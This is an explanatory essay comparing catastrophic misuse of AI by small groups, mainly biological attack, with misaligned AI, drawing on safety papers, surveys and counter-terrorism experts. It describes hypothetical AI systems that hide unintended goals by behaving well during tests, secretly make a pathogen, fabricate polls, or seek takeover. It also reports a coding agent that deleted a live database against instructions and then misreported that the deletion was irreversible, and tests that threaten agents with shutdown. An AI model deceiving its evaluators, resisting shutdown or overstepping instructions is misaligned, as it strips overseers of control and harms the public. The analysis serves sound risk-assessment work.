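# Misuse by Small Groups and Misaligned AI: How to Compare Two Catastrophic Risks

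## The two threat models and what it means to rank them

Much of the debate about catastrophic risk from AI concerns two dangers. A few people could use an AI system to carry out a mass-casualty attack, or an AI system could itself act against the people who run it. Researchers, AI companies and governments have limited money and staff to spend on these dangers, and they disagree about which should get more.

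Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a man who wants to kill as many strangers as he can has tried for years to start an epidemic but lacks the skill. An AI system helps him succeed. The new disease spreads through several countries before any health agency recognises it, and two million people die. In the second, a company lets an AI system run much of the work in its laboratories. During training, the system acquired a goal that nobody at the company intended, and the company's tests miss this because the system behaves well during tests. The people who could shut it down stand in the way of that goal, so it secretly uses the laboratories to produce the same disease, which again kills two million people.

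A doctor treating the sick could not tell the two epidemics apart. Police might have caught the man by watching him, but at the company there was no suspect to watch. A developer might also have stopped the man by training its system to refuse dangerous requests, but the same training might have changed nothing in the laboratories, because nobody there made such a request.

### The terms of the comparison

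Each case sketches a *threat model*, an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and what now prevents it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how to build a threat model for harm caused by users. The analyst asks what the AI system can do and what kind of person might exploit that and how, then lays out a realistic path to the harm and estimates the damage. A developer can then work out which abilities to test for.

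*Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause, as the man does. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and operators did not intend, as in the laboratories. Shah and colleagues separate the two by whether the adversary is the user or the AI, because defences against hostile people differ a good deal from defences against hostile systems. They count harm as misalignment only if the system causes it knowingly, a term they deliberately define broadly. If the company's system had released the disease through error, they would call it a mistake, and they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most mistakes of that severity. Some cases involve both a hostile person and a hostile system, and some writers doubt that the distinction is useful.

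The laboratory epidemic might be all of the harm, or it might be one step in a *takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out the usual argument for expecting a takeover by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a future AI better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Power and resources help with almost any aim, so an AGI with nearly any unintended aim would have a reason to acquire them, and to dominate humanity if it could. The paper defends this argument as credible, not proven. A takeover could also happen without an attack, if people handed over control gradually and found years later that they could not take it back.

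A *small group* is a lone actor or a non-state group without the resources of a government programme. Most of the debate about small groups concerns biological attack, because a contagious disease can spread with little further effort from the attacker. Few other weapons within a small group's reach could kill as many people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus as an example of rapid spread. Within 100 days of its detection, it had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe.

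*Catastrophe* here means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, which both epidemics reach. Sources set different thresholds, which changes what their probabilities mean. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or damage to intangible goods such as democracy on the scale of a civilisation. The survey's percentages are therefore not probabilities of a million deaths.

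An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. An event can kill a very large number of people without being existential. Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll of the Black Death at 200 million, which they equate to four billion deaths at today's population, and humanity recovered. A permanent dystopia would qualify even if most people lived through it. So an epidemic started by a small group could far exceed the threshold for a catastrophe without being existential, while a takeover comes close to existential by definition because it is lasting.

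The last term, *uplift*, applies to the misuse case and means the increase in what a person can do with an AI system over what they could do with other available tools. If the man could have got equally far with a search engine and a shelf of textbooks, the AI system gave him no uplift, however many of his questions it answered, and safeguards on it would not have saved anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Failing to rule out uplift is a reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than measuring uplift. In the laboratory case, the questions are instead whether the system is able to do such a thing and whether it would.

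### The pair among other dangers from AI

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks from AI by four causes. Malicious use is the intentional cause, in which people set out to do harm with AI. AI races are the environmental cause, in which competitive pressure leads companies and states to deploy AI systems they would otherwise hold back, or to hand decisions over to those systems. Organisational failure is the accidental cause, and covers leaks, thefts and poor safety culture at AI developers. Rogue AI is the internal cause, which arises because a system more intelligent than its makers is hard to control.

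The man's epidemic is a case of malicious use, and the laboratory epidemic is a case of rogue AI. Races and organisational failures can lead to either. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one chain in which a company in a race saves money on information security, someone leaks its model, and a malicious person gets hold of it. In another, a research team under the same pressure mistakes advances in general ability for advances in safety and releases a system that nobody can control. Slowing a race or tightening a company's security could therefore lower both risks, so ranking them is no reason to neglect such work.

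Other authors divide the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues use three groups and place loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also has three groups, divided by who or what is mainly responsible for the harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing as a new country inside a data centre, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. The country might have hostile aims of its own. It might obey whoever hires it, including terrorists. Or a dictator or a company might have built it to dominate everyone else.

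| Source | The lone attacker | The misaligned system | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | AI race; organisational risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes; structural risks |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Misuse | Misalignment | Systemic risks |
| Amodei | Misuse for destruction | Autonomy risks | Misuse for seizing power; economic disruption; indirect effects |

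Amodei's list is the only one of the five that gives seizure of power by the already powerful its own heading. Hendrycks and colleagues include it under malicious use, but call it "top-down" misuse to distinguish it from "bottom-up" misuse by individuals and small groups. The remedies for the two can conflict, because limiting powerful AI to a few trusted actors makes terrorism harder but also gives those actors the means to entrench themselves.

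Misuse by states and by powerful insiders, such as the people who control an AI company, is a separate threat model from misuse by small groups. States can hire scientists, so AI help with basic skills would add much less to a state's biological weapons programme than to the efforts of one person working alone. Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries that developed such programmes in the twentieth century, all without AI. Safeguards that stop members of the public are also a weak defence against insiders with the authority to remove them.

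A comparison can go wrong if it treats all misuse risk as risk from small groups. When Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn of a misuse catastrophe, they mainly mean people who control an AGI and use it to subjugate everyone else. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, counts every existential risk that comes from human decisions about AI as misuse, and he judges war to be the biggest. He puts terrorists with AI-made weapons under a separate heading, "decay", which covers the ways a society becomes fragile. He says he scored his scenarios by first intuition. Even if both works are right about the size of misuse risk, most of that risk comes from governments and other powerful actors, so it does little to support ranking misuse by small groups above misaligned AI.

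### What "priority" can mean

Someone who says that one of these risks should have priority may mean that it is larger, that it will arrive sooner, or that additional effort would do more good there. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

Size is the most familiar meaning. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then spreading effort in proportion to expected harm. Where the harm is death, the measure is *expected deaths*, the probability of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. Suppose, with numbers invented for the arithmetic, that an epidemic killing two million people has a probability of 1 per cent over some period, and that a takeover killing all eight billion people alive has a probability of 0.01 per cent:

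- epidemic: 0.01 × 2,000,000 = 20,000 expected deaths
- takeover: 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected deaths

The takeover is a hundred times less likely, but its expected loss is still forty times larger. If its probability were one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the order would reverse, and no evidence may be good enough to rule out the lower figure. The calculation also leaves out people who would have been born later, and whether to count them is itself disputed.

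Timing can favor a different ranking than size does. If AI systems can help a small group cause a catastrophe before any system is capable of a takeover, that is a reason to work on misuse now, regardless of which risk is larger. The reason is weaker if misalignment takes longer to solve. A danger eight years away is already urgent if it needs ten years of research, while one two years away can wait a little if it needs only six months of work.

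The third meaning, how far one more researcher or one more million dollars would reduce expected deaths, is the useful one for anyone with a budget. Suppose a further million dollars would cut the epidemic risk by 1 per cent of its value but the takeover risk by only 0.01 per cent, because nobody yet knows how to spend it effectively. On the figures above, the money would prevent 200 expected deaths if spent on the epidemic risk and 80 if spent on the takeover risk. Dividing money in proportion to expected harm would nevertheless send forty times as much to the takeover risk, because that rule ignores how tractable each problem is and how much other people already spend on it. The answer also depends on who does the work, since a virologist and a machine-learning engineer can do quite different things with a year.

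Much of the disagreement about misuse and misalignment is between people answering different questions. Someone who ranks misuse first because they expect it sooner does not contradict someone who ranks misalignment first because they think the catastrophe would be larger.

### Why people order them differently

Those who rank misuse first argue that people who want to kill strangers already exist, and that the least skilled among them would gain the most from a capable assistant. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei, who takes both dangers seriously, as warning of "a serious risk of a major attack" with casualties potentially in the millions. A contributor to the online discussion *loss of alignment is not the high order bit for ai risk* adds that hostile people could do real harm with AI well short of AGI, long before a misaligned AGI could.

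People who rank misalignment first do so mainly because of its worst outcome, an AI takeover. They argue that the survivors of an attack by a small group, even a terrible one, can rebuild and improve their defences, whereas a takeover would last. The misaligned system would also work against every attempt to contain it, and might be better at this than any human attacker.

Others refuse to rank the two risks. Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to act on its own, and what follows will look much like misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are cautious for a different reason. Some techniques that make a system follow human intentions plausibly also make it more useful to people with bad intentions, so work to reduce misalignment could raise the risk of misuse.

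### The order of steps

An analyst comparing the two risks has to sort the scenarios into misuse and misalignment first, because moving cases between the categories can change the answer. The analyst then assesses the human threat without AI, including who wants to kill on this scale and what has stopped them so far. Counter-terrorism and biosecurity practitioners know most about this. Estimating what AI adds comes after that assessment because uplift matters only where someone would use it, and the analyst then has to convert the results of uplift tests into a probability of an attack. Misaligned AI has no comparable history of attempts at mass killing, so its probability needs a separate estimate from different evidence. Expert surveys offer a rough check on both figures, although Saeri and colleagues note that few have systematically compared AI risks such as misuse and malfunction. Finally,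 the analyst can put the two estimates on one scale and ask whether the result should change what researchers work on and what governments and companies require.

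## Deciding whether a scenario is misuse or misalignment

The usual way to sort a disaster involving AI is to ask who wanted it: the people involved, the AI, or nobody in power, which makes it an accident. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, finds this less helpful in specific scenarios, where several parties may want different things. Four questions do better than one:

1. Who chose the harmful goal?
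2. Would the operator stop the system if they understood what it was doing?
3. How large and well resourced is the actor?
4. Which barrier failed?

The operator is whoever runs the system or gives it its task, and is often not the developer who built it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, warns that a scheme can cover every case and still be useless. Sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, for example, would cover every case. The four questions are worth asking only if the answers change where an analyst looks for evidence or which defences could work.

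### What each question separates

A scenario is probably misuse if a person chose the harmful goal, and probably misalignment if nobody gave the system that goal. For misuse, the analyst then needs to know how many people would choose such a goal, while the evidence for misalignment lies in how developers train and test their systems. Authors largely agree that a person chooses the goal in misuse. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks from published work, codes each risk by who causes it and whether they do so on purpose. Descriptions of misuse consistently had a human acting intentionally, while descriptions of many other kinds of risk were not consistent about cause or intent.

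But choosing a goal is a matter of degree. Criminal law distinguishes a person who aims to cause a death from one who knows a death will follow, one who knowingly risks it, and one who should have seen the danger. Misuse, defined as intended harm, clearly covers the first. Most of the later difficulties in classifying scenarios involve the other three.

The question about stopping the system tests whether the system and its operator are in conflict. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that helps to plan a new city. It fabricates polls in favour of its own layout and hides complaints because it believes people would agree with the plan "if they knew better". The planners would presumably stop the system if they discovered the fake polls, which would put it in conflict with them regardless of that belief. An operator who would let the system continue despite knowing everything it did is at least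 part of the danger.

Whether the operator *would* stop the system is separate from whether they *can*. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unintended results. The planners' system is misaligned, but they have not yet lost control of it because they could still switch it off.

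The actor's size determines which estimate of misuse a scenario belongs to, not whether the scenario is misuse or misalignment. Critch and Russell similarly divide deliberate harm into harm by states and harm by criminals at the end of their decision tree. Size matters for misaligned systems too. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo contrasts a misaligned AI on a single server with one that a company has deployed to a million people and one that runs throughout a major military.

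The question about barriers checks the other answers. A refusal that a hostile user got around points to misuse, and a test that failed to reveal a system's real aim points to misalignment. An analyst should list every barrier that failed, because looking only at the last one can be misleading. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrate this with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake, so better vision software would not have prevented the death. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors while a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project.

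### Krueger's objection and the reply

Some researchers think that dividing the risks by intention does more harm than good. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) objects to sorting existential risks from AI into misuse and accidents, a category that includes takeover by misaligned AI. Krueger expects developers and companies to deploy AI recklessly, ignoring the harm to everyone else. He argues that calling the resulting disaster an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal gain. He calls this kind of risk structural, a term from Zwetsloot and Dafoe for danger that would remain much the same if any one person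 behaved differently.

Grace's own example illustrates Krueger's point. Bob can buy an AI that plans business strategy, and his firm will thrive with it and struggle without it. He suspects that if everyone does the same, such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. The systems do eventually take control, and they fill the future with thriving businesses that are of no value to anyone. Bob knowingly accepted this outcome, which resembles misuse, but the values it satisfied belonged to the AI systems. Grace concludes that the disaster needed both a human misuser and a misaligned AI.

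The argument that followed Krueger's post was partly about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded as if nobody had done wrong. Krueger agreed this was a good point.

In a reply more relevant to comparing the risks, another commenter, Steven Byrnes, asked Krueger to consider two cases in which an AGI kills everyone, one where the people who turned it on wanted that and one where they did not. Byrnes found that newcomers assume people wanted the AGI to do this even after repeated correction, so researchers need words for the difference. The problem still exists. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes policymakers as increasingly aware of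 misuse but less aware of misalignment.

The strength of the reply depends on what "wanted" means. Krueger asked whether intending an outcome means seeking it or merely being able to predict it, and added that a known side effect is not an accident. Later in the comments on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Byrnes raised a hard case himself. Two countries at war each order an AGI to help them win, even if that means killing people on the other side, and together the two systems kill everyone. Byrnes would call this neither misuse nor unintended behaviour, since each system did what its generals asked. Krueger answered that the designers hardly intended to wipe out humanity, and suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications. Byrnes conceded that the line was "pretty solid" rather than "rock solid", and treated such cases as exceptions.

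The reply works for small groups, because a man who sets out to kill as many strangers as he can has sought their deaths by any definition. It is much weaker for companies and governments, which may foresee a catastrophe, not want it, and still take the risk. Krueger's objection therefore applies mainly to the misalignment side of this comparison. If a company rushes out a system that later takes over, the mechanism is misalignment and the cause is partly negligence. Calling the case misalignment does not clear the company of blame, and an estimate of how likely such a case is has to include the pressure to rush as well as the technical difficulty of alignment.

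### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

In his 2024 talk, which he offered as a provocation, Ngo objected that misuse of AI agents will look the same as misalignment "except for the very first bit", the decision to do harm. He proposed replacing both categories with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power by illegitimate means. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations could both be such coalitions. The humans or the AIs might be in charge, and nobody might know which. Ngo thinks who is in charge makes no difference to most technical and policy work, and he gives monitoring as an example of work that applies in both cases.

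He makes a good case about how to respond to an attack already under way. A security team that finds hostile software spreading through a hospital network has to contain it before anyone knows who, if anyone, is directing it, and the team may never find out. It could also waste time looking for a human culprit when there is none.

To estimate probability, however, an analyst mostly needs to know whether a person or an AI system took the first step. How often people order AI systems to kill depends on how many people want mass death and can get hold of a capable system. How often systems start on harm unprompted depends on what training has produced in them, not on the number of terrorists. The first step also affects which defences are available. Reliable refusal of harmful orders stops a human leader from using a system, but it doesn't help when the system is in charge, because then the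 system needs no orders. Arresting the human members would break up some coalitions but only hinder others.

The definition also fits small groups awkwardly because it depends on seizing power, which someone who wants to kill strangers and then die is not trying to do. Ngo lists terrorist groups among his examples, so he evidently means to include them, but his wording, applied strictly, would exclude the kind of attacker who causes most concern in the debate about biological weapons. The term "misaligned coalition" works best for cases where humans and AIs cooperate and outsiders cannot tell who leads.

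### Three cases

The table applies the four questions to a person who asks a model for help with an attack, an agent that harms outsiders while doing a legitimate task, and an attacker who loses control of the system he is using.

| Question | Request for help | Legitimate task | Attacker loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the harmful goal? | The person | No person | The attacker chose some of the harm |
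| Would the operator stop the system? | No | Usually | Yes, once it exceeds the plan |
| How large is the actor? | One person or a few | Any size | Small, though the system may gain wider reach |
| Which barrier failed? | Refusals, monitoring, policing | Training, testing, oversight | Some from both lists |
| Result | Misuse | Misalignment or mistake | Mixed |

The request for help is a fairly simple case of misuse, although somebody could argue that the model was also misaligned, because the developer trained it to refuse and it complied. The model was following a stranger's order, not pursuing an aim of its own. Its safeguards were too weak, which is the failure that defences against misuse exist to prevent. Some official language blurs this distinction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise one example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate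 in September 2025. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that deviates from established rules or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that covers a model that an attacker has persuaded to bypass its safeguards, even if the model does exactly what the attacker wants.

Agents have already caused harm during ordinary work, although the public record contains nothing close to a catastrophe. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, a vendor blog post, describes how an AI coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 after its users had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could undo the deletion. No attacker was involved, and the operator would almost certainly have stopped the agent, having already tried. OpenAI reported a more recent agent incident in July 2026. In biology, Homeland Security Newswire's *The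 Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has started a weapons project by itself, but warns that an agent pursuing a permissible goal could take a dangerous path to it.

Researchers have looked for this kind of behaviour in constructed tests. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, describes hand-built scenarios that either threatened the model with shutdown or replacement, or gave it a task that conflicted with the objective in its standing instructions. The paper concludes from such findings that harmless-looking contexts with competing objectives can lead an agent to weigh the user's benefit against harm to other people. Tests built to provoke a conflict show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in normal use.

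Whether a scenario is misuse or misalignment can depend on the operator's attitude, even when the system is the same. Suppose a logistics firm asks an agent to get a late shipment through a port, and the agent disables the port's scheduling software so that its own cargo moves first. Medicines spoil on the other ships. If the firm's manager would have been horrified, this is misalignment, or a mistake if nothing in the system or its training reflected the fact that its actions would bring the software down. If the manager learns what the agent is doing and lets it continue because the cargo is moving, it becomes much harder to call the agent misaligned with its operator. But the manager never sought to spoil the medicines, so this conduct resembles what Critch and Russell call wilful indifference more than terrorism. They use the term for people who build AI and let it do widespread harm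 as a side effect of profit. An analyst should leave the manager's case out of the estimate for small-group attacks.

Scenarios in which an attacker loses control of the AI are the hardest to classify. For example, an extremist group might download an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. The group removes the safeguards and orders the system to disable hospital computers in one country. The system does so, then spreads to countries where the group's own supporters live and evades every attempt to shut it down. The group intended the harm in the first country but would have stopped the rest if it could.

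Rob Bensinger, replying to Krueger, would classify a case like this as an accident. His example was someone who tries to become dictator but fails to align the AI, and he reasoned that a person's wishes make no difference if they cannot achieve them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue similarly that people can carry out a plan with an AGI only if it is aligned well enough to obey them, so catastrophic misuse seems to depend on some success at alignment. The definition that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use also makes the operator's motive irrelevant once the operator can no longer contain the results.

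These arguments are stronger for a would-be dictator than for the extremists. A dictator needs an AI that goes on obeying for years, and gets nothing if it stops. The extremists needed it to obey only until it had shut down the hospitals, and people may have died there before anything went wrong with the plan. Their wishes also explain why the system was running without safeguards. Arresting the group in time would have prevented the whole disaster, so an account of its causes should include what the group did. The most accurate description is misuse until the system departs from the plan, and a mixture of misuse and misalignment after that. This description can be hard to apply in practice, because investigators may be unable to tell when the system departed from the plan or which deaths resulted.

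A scenario that mixes misuse and misalignment can also begin with the AI. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own parameters from the company that holds them. Both the AI and the person intend harm, possibly for quite different ends, so both are correct answers to the question of who chose the goal.

### How double counting follows

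Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For mixed scenarios they recommend including the defences from each area, which is sensible because an extra defence does no harm. But the overlap can cause double counting when someone adds the probabilities of misuse and misalignment, because the teams estimating each can both include the same mixed scenarios.

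Suppose that over some period the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 per cent from misuse alone, 0.3 per cent from misalignment alone, and 0.4 per cent from a mixture of the two. These numbers are invented. Suppose also, for simplicity, that at most one catastrophe can happen.

- The misuse team reports 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 per cent.
- The misalignment team reports 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 per cent.
- Adding the two reports gives 1.6 per cent, but the true total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2 per cent.

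How the mixed scenarios are counted affects the ranking of the two risks more than their total. Counting them only as misuse makes misuse three times as likely as misalignment, 0.9 against 0.3 per cent. Counting them only as misalignment makes misalignment more likely, 0.7 against 0.5 per cent. The two analysts would therefore disagree about which risk is larger even though they agree about every scenario.

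Estimates of what prevention can achieve overlap in the same way. In the hospital attack, arresting the extremists would have averted the catastrophe. Work that kept the system to its orders might also have averted it, if deaths in one country would have stayed below a million. Either programme alone could remove the whole 0.4 per cent, but funding both cannot remove 0.8 per cent.

Real surveys have the same weakness. Martin draws on one that asked researchers to assign probabilities to several kinds of AI catastrophe. Going by the medians, war, misuse and "other" together received about 40 per cent of the probability, and "other" alone received 20 per cent. On Martin's broad definition, misuse could account for as much as 40 per cent, or about 20 per cent if "other" is excluded. Neither figure isolates misuse by small groups, and some of what respondents described under "other", such as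 failures between automated systems, may be neither misuse nor misalignment.

An analyst can avoid most of this by giving mixed scenarios a separate row and ranking the risks twice, once with that row added to misuse and once with it added to misalignment. If the order stays the same, how the mixed scenarios are classified does not affect the ranking. If it changes, the analyst needs a better estimate of those scenarios before saying which risk is larger. Scenarios like Bob's, in which nobody sought the harm but somebody knowingly accepted it, also need a separate row, or they will be left out of both estimates.

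## How counter-terrorism and biosecurity practitioners judge a biological threat

Police, intelligence officers and biosecurity specialists assessed the danger from small groups long before chatbots existed. They usually begin with a particular kind of actor, such as an apocalyptic cult or an embittered laboratory worker, and assess its intent, capability and opportunity. *Intent* is whether the actor wants to cause mass death by disease. *Capability* covers the skill, money and organisation an attack would require. *Opportunity* depends on the actor's circumstances, including its access to what it needs and the chance that someone notices in time to stop an attack.

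An attack needs all three together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a country would kill on this scale if they could, and that one person in 10,000 has the skill. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, so about nine in ten such countries would have no one with both. If a new tool raises the share of people with the skill to one in 100, the expected number rises to 10, even though no more people have the motive.

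Skill and motive are probably related. Learning to work with dangerous pathogens takes years alongside colleagues who might notice something wrong, and someone who wants to kill strangers may lack the patience or stability for it. If so, the true overlap is smaller than 0.1. But a tool that replaced the years of training would also remove that filter.

### Why biological attacks are rare

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, thinks people should begin by asking of terrorism "why there is so little of it". In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he answers that most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Universities in the United States award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history,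 the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that having the skills does not necessarily make people want to use them. The comparison is a little exaggerated because most of those graduates never handle a dangerous pathogen, but even a small fraction of them is a large number of people who could have attempted an attack and did not.

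Intelligence officers focus on people who want to carry out biological attacks. Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said while answering questions after a speech in October 2026 that many terrorists since al-Qaeda in 2001 "would dearly love" a chemical, biological or radiological weapon but had not found one easy to acquire, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

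Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 2024, also emphasize how hard biological weapons are to develop. If it were simple, they argue, more states and terrorist groups would have got satisfactory results. Non-state groups have so far managed only basic attacks. The article's forecast that AI "in its current configurations" was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years applied to the systems of that time, but its historical argument does not depend on which AI systems exist.

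How much AI matters depends heavily on which explanation is right. A better assistant could change a great deal if many people want to attack but cannot, but it changes little if few people want to. Batalis doubts that anyone can tell from the historical record, because it contains fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, whereas analysts of cyberattacks can draw on a huge number of successes and failures. With so few cases, practitioners study each one closely.

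### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader preached an approaching apocalypse. It had thousands of members, ample money and its own scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to make and use biological weapons, but these attempts caused no known deaths. It had more success with chemical weapons, and on 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, by Transformer's count. The cult's original plan could have killed hundreds and perhaps thousands. Manheim says the toll was lower because the cult had made a weapon without working out where and how to use it.

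Police pressure may also have triggered the subway attack and made it less deadly, because the cult expected raids within days and attacked in a hurry. But the Japanese police had been slow to act. When the cult first killed people with a nerve agent, releasing sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, the police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Aum therefore remained able to attack for months afterward.

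Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, thinks this operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side. Most tests of AI for biological risk cover laboratory work. If other groups are like Aum, they may fail at planning even after their laboratory work succeeds, so these tests could miss important help that AI gives with planning.

The anthrax letters are nearly the reverse case. In the weeks after 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where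 the spores came from.

If the FBI was right, one insider did what a rich cult with its own laboratories could not. He had the training, and his job gave him access to the material and a reason to handle it, so security rules that keep outsiders away from pathogens gave little protection against him. He seems not to have wanted to kill as many people as possible, since the letters told their recipients about the anthrax or advised them to take penicillin. Investigators took almost seven years to settle on him.

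The insider and the cult differed mainly in *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Lentzos and colleagues explain that biology demands so much of it because living organisms evolve and react to their surroundings and to handling, whereas the material for a nuclear weapon behaves in physically predictable ways. Problems therefore arise at every stage, and people learn to solve them only through long trial and error. The researchers consider skill in handling pathogens a greater barrier than getting hold of materials.

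Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that organisation also matters. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which covers Aum as well as the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes, she argues that teams hold such knowledge collectively and that bad management can destroy it. Secrecy adds to the problem by separating people who need to learn from one another. A terrorist cell has to work in secret, so by her argument it starts at a disadvantage that money and equipment do not remove.

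Götting questions how firm the tacit knowledge barrier is. He suggests that people may call this knowledge tacit because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A language model can hold them. If he is right, some of what looked like manual skill was information that nobody had assembled. Having that information would not help with unsteady pipetting, or with the mistrust and disorder inside a cult.

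### Which actors worry which experts

Counter-terrorism officers most often encounter unskilled individuals. McCallum (2025) said in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* that his teams once dealt with larger networks but now mostly investigate individuals and small groups. MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020. One in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests was of a child under 17. Many of these people have violent intent, but few have a laboratory or any training. It is also not obvious that they would choose disease if they could. Transformer describes the average mass shooter in the United States as a man in his mid-thirties who acts alone and has no special expertise, and leaves open whether he would prefer a biological weapon to a gun.

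Nevertheless, one of McCallum's concerns in October 2026 was that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could gain capability if the guardrails on AI models fail. Amodei shares that fear. The one randomised laboratory trial of novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, but models have improved since.

Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people. A virology researcher with a grudge already has the tacit knowledge and a plausible reason to be in the laboratory, so AI would only have to fill the gaps. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks reaches a similar view on technical grounds. He thinks the work still requires people with hands-on training, even with AI, but tens of thousands of workers have the relevant vocational skills, and he expects the team and budget needed to alter a virus to keep shrinking. A small skilled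 team is still more likely to give itself away than a lone attacker, because each extra member might talk or lose heart.

State programmes have the people, the money and official cover, so a lack of capability or opportunity rarely stops them. They hold back mainly for lack of intent, because a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it and others could retaliate against its cities and army. Even so, Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons.

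Individual experts do not always focus on just one of these actors. Filippa Lentzos and her co-authors discuss both states and violent groups. They object mainly to assessments that consider technology alone, and want structured ones that include the social and political reasons someone would choose a biological weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, discussed states when journalists asked him about Anthropic's disclosures. He set out the evidence he would need before linking scientific work to a weapons programme. Manheim worries about skilled actors and what they might be able to design. He said he was not sure how far off a custom-made pandemic pathogen was, and found that uncertainty "very, very worrying".

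Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the most alarmed of the group about tools that anyone can use. In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance reports that Esvelt shared conversations he considered dangerous from several public chatbots and withheld others as too dangerous to share. The article describes him as "something of a Cassandra" in his field. Such conversations are much better evidence of what chatbots will tell an expert who knows what to ask than of whether a novice could act on the answers, which is the step Lentzos and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley consider difficult.

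### One plan for every kind of outbreak

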